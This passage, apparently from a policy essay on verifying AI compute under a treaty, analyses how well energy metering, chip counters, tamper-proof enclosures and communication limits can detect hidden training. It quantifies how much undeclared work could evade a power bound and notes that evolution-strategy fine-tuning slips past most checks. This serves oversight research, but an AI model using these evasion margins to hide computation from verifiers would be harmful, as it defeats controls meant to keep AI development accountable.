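A verifier doesn't need to know what kind of job is running to bound how much computation the chips could have done. The power bound from the last section relies on the fact that every operation uses energy, whether or not it belongs to a known algorithm. Kimpson and colleagues compare the total metered energy with the most an honest operator could have used, so hidden work goes unnoticed as long as it doesn't push the total above that maximum.

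The worst case combines the cheapest declared operations, the lowest overhead and the cheapest hidden operations. Let u be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. With the energies measured on an A100, hidden work as a share of capacity can't exceed

2.14u + 0.26

because of the energy, or

2 × (1 − u)

because of the time left over, in which 8-bit hidden operations run at double speed. More declared work provides more cover for hidden energy use but leaves less time for hidden work. The two limits are equal when u is 0.42, which gives the worst case of 1.16.

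The derivation assumes that the operator can't tamper with the meter and that the declared work ran in the declared format, which the verifier has to check separately. It assumes nothing about the training algorithm. The true maximum may be below 1.16, because a single schedule may not be able to reach all three extremes at once. Kimpson and colleagues built a schedule that hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity and passed the energy test, so for this chip the maximum lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

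The bound falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. The table's last column shows how long 10,000 A100s would take to do 10²⁴ hidden operations, the Scher draft's limit on a training run, if each chip behaved like the measured one.

| What the verifier knows or assumes, cumulatively | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity | Days to reach 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 | 3 |
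| The real energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 11 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as in two measured Transformer configurations | 0.071 | 52 |
| The chip's overhead is that of a chip already loaded with work | 0.059 | 63 |

The third row improves the bound most, but it assumes that each hidden operation uses at least 2.53 picojoules. The 8-bit operations that use the least energy, 0.51 picojoules each, multiply zeros and compute nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues therefore measured part of a real language model processing real text, where each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules. They don't claim that all useful computation uses this much energy, and an unfamiliar algorithm might use less per operation. Without the third row, the bound is 0.28, and 10,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ hidden operations in about 13 days.

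Even at 0.059, the same 10,000 chips could do 10²² hidden operations in about 15 hours, roughly as many as Sarkar and colleagues used in their largest fine-tuning run with an evolution strategy. The power bound can therefore slow a very large hidden run but can't rule out a modest one. Kimpson and colleagues also measured only A100s, and they have no version of the bound for a data centre whose operator can choose how to divide work among chips.

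A chip could count its own operations more precisely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would measure quantities such as clock cycles in a protected area. Each chip would sign its results with a secret key that no other chip holds, so the verifier could check that a reading came from a particular chip. The count would cover any algorithm, but the guarantee would depend on protecting the counter from an operator with physical access to it.

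### When the difference lies in how someone uses the results

One objection to all passive detection is that training is not a distinctive kind of computation. A researcher might score 30 slightly altered copies of a model on the same mathematics problems to see how sensitive the model is to small changes. Training with an evolution strategy does the same thing before each update. Until someone uses the scores to change the weights, the two jobs are identical, so the total variation distance between their readings is zero for any sensor.

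In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) accept a general version of this point about their own proposal, which would give the verifier far more than power readings. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can see the data and instructions going in and out. Even this processor could separate acceptable from unacceptable uses only where the computations themselves differ. For example, it couldn't tell whether someone searching a computer system for weaknesses meant to repair or exploit them.

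The objection is weaker for training than for misuse, because training eventually changes the weights. A processor with access to the data could detect new weights, and re-running sampled answers could show that the answers no longer come from the declared model. The objection still applies fully when the verifier has only a power meter, and to the scoring stage of an evolution strategy no matter which sensor is used.

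A verifier may not need to recognise training if it can limit what any method could achieve. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to limit how many chips work together. One fixes nearly isolated groups of chips at the start, much as Scher and Thiergart proposed. The other gives each chip a cryptographic identity and caps how many others it may exchange data with, and a regulator could adjust the cap. By the treaty draft's estimate, an isolated group of 128 H100s would need about three months to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, whatever algorithm it ran.

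The group must be truly isolated, though. Whatever the algorithm, a group's final weights depend only on what it started with, what it computed and what it received, so limiting the data it receives limits how much other groups can contribute. At Scher and Thiergart's 125 kilobytes a second, a group could receive 10.8 gigabytes a day, most of the size of a model with 7 billion weights. A limit of 1 kilobyte a second would be too slow for a busy chatbot service. But even at that speed, the uncompressed scores for one of Sarkar and colleagues' updates to a model of that size, about 33 kilobytes, would cross the link in about half a minute. No one has proved how much data groups must exchange to train a model usefully together, so the limit is not guaranteed to work against unknown methods. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that better ways of training across distant sites would weaken limits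 on cluster size.

Memory limits have a similar gap. A tight limit would restrict backpropagation, but any chip with enough memory to serve a model has nearly enough to fine-tune it with MeZO or an evolution strategy.

That leaves total computation, which restricts the methods that are hardest to detect more than it restricts backpropagation, at least in pretraining. Sarkar and colleagues' evolution strategy used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as backpropagation to pretrain a very small language model. If that ratio held at larger scales, 10²⁴ FLOP of such training would achieve about as much as 6 × 10²¹ FLOP of backpropagation, which is below the level at which the treaty draft starts to require approval. A better algorithm could remove this disadvantage.

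The penalty no longer applies in fine-tuning, since evolution strategies roughly match reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation. Combined limits on computation and communication therefore answer the objection well for large pretraining runs, which the treaty draft is mainly meant to prevent, but poorly for fine-tuning, where a modest amount of computation can add useful abilities and the verifier has to check the weights or re-run the declared work. For uses that no device can tell apart, Petrie and colleagues recommend on-site inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work, which can provide information about how people intend to use the results.
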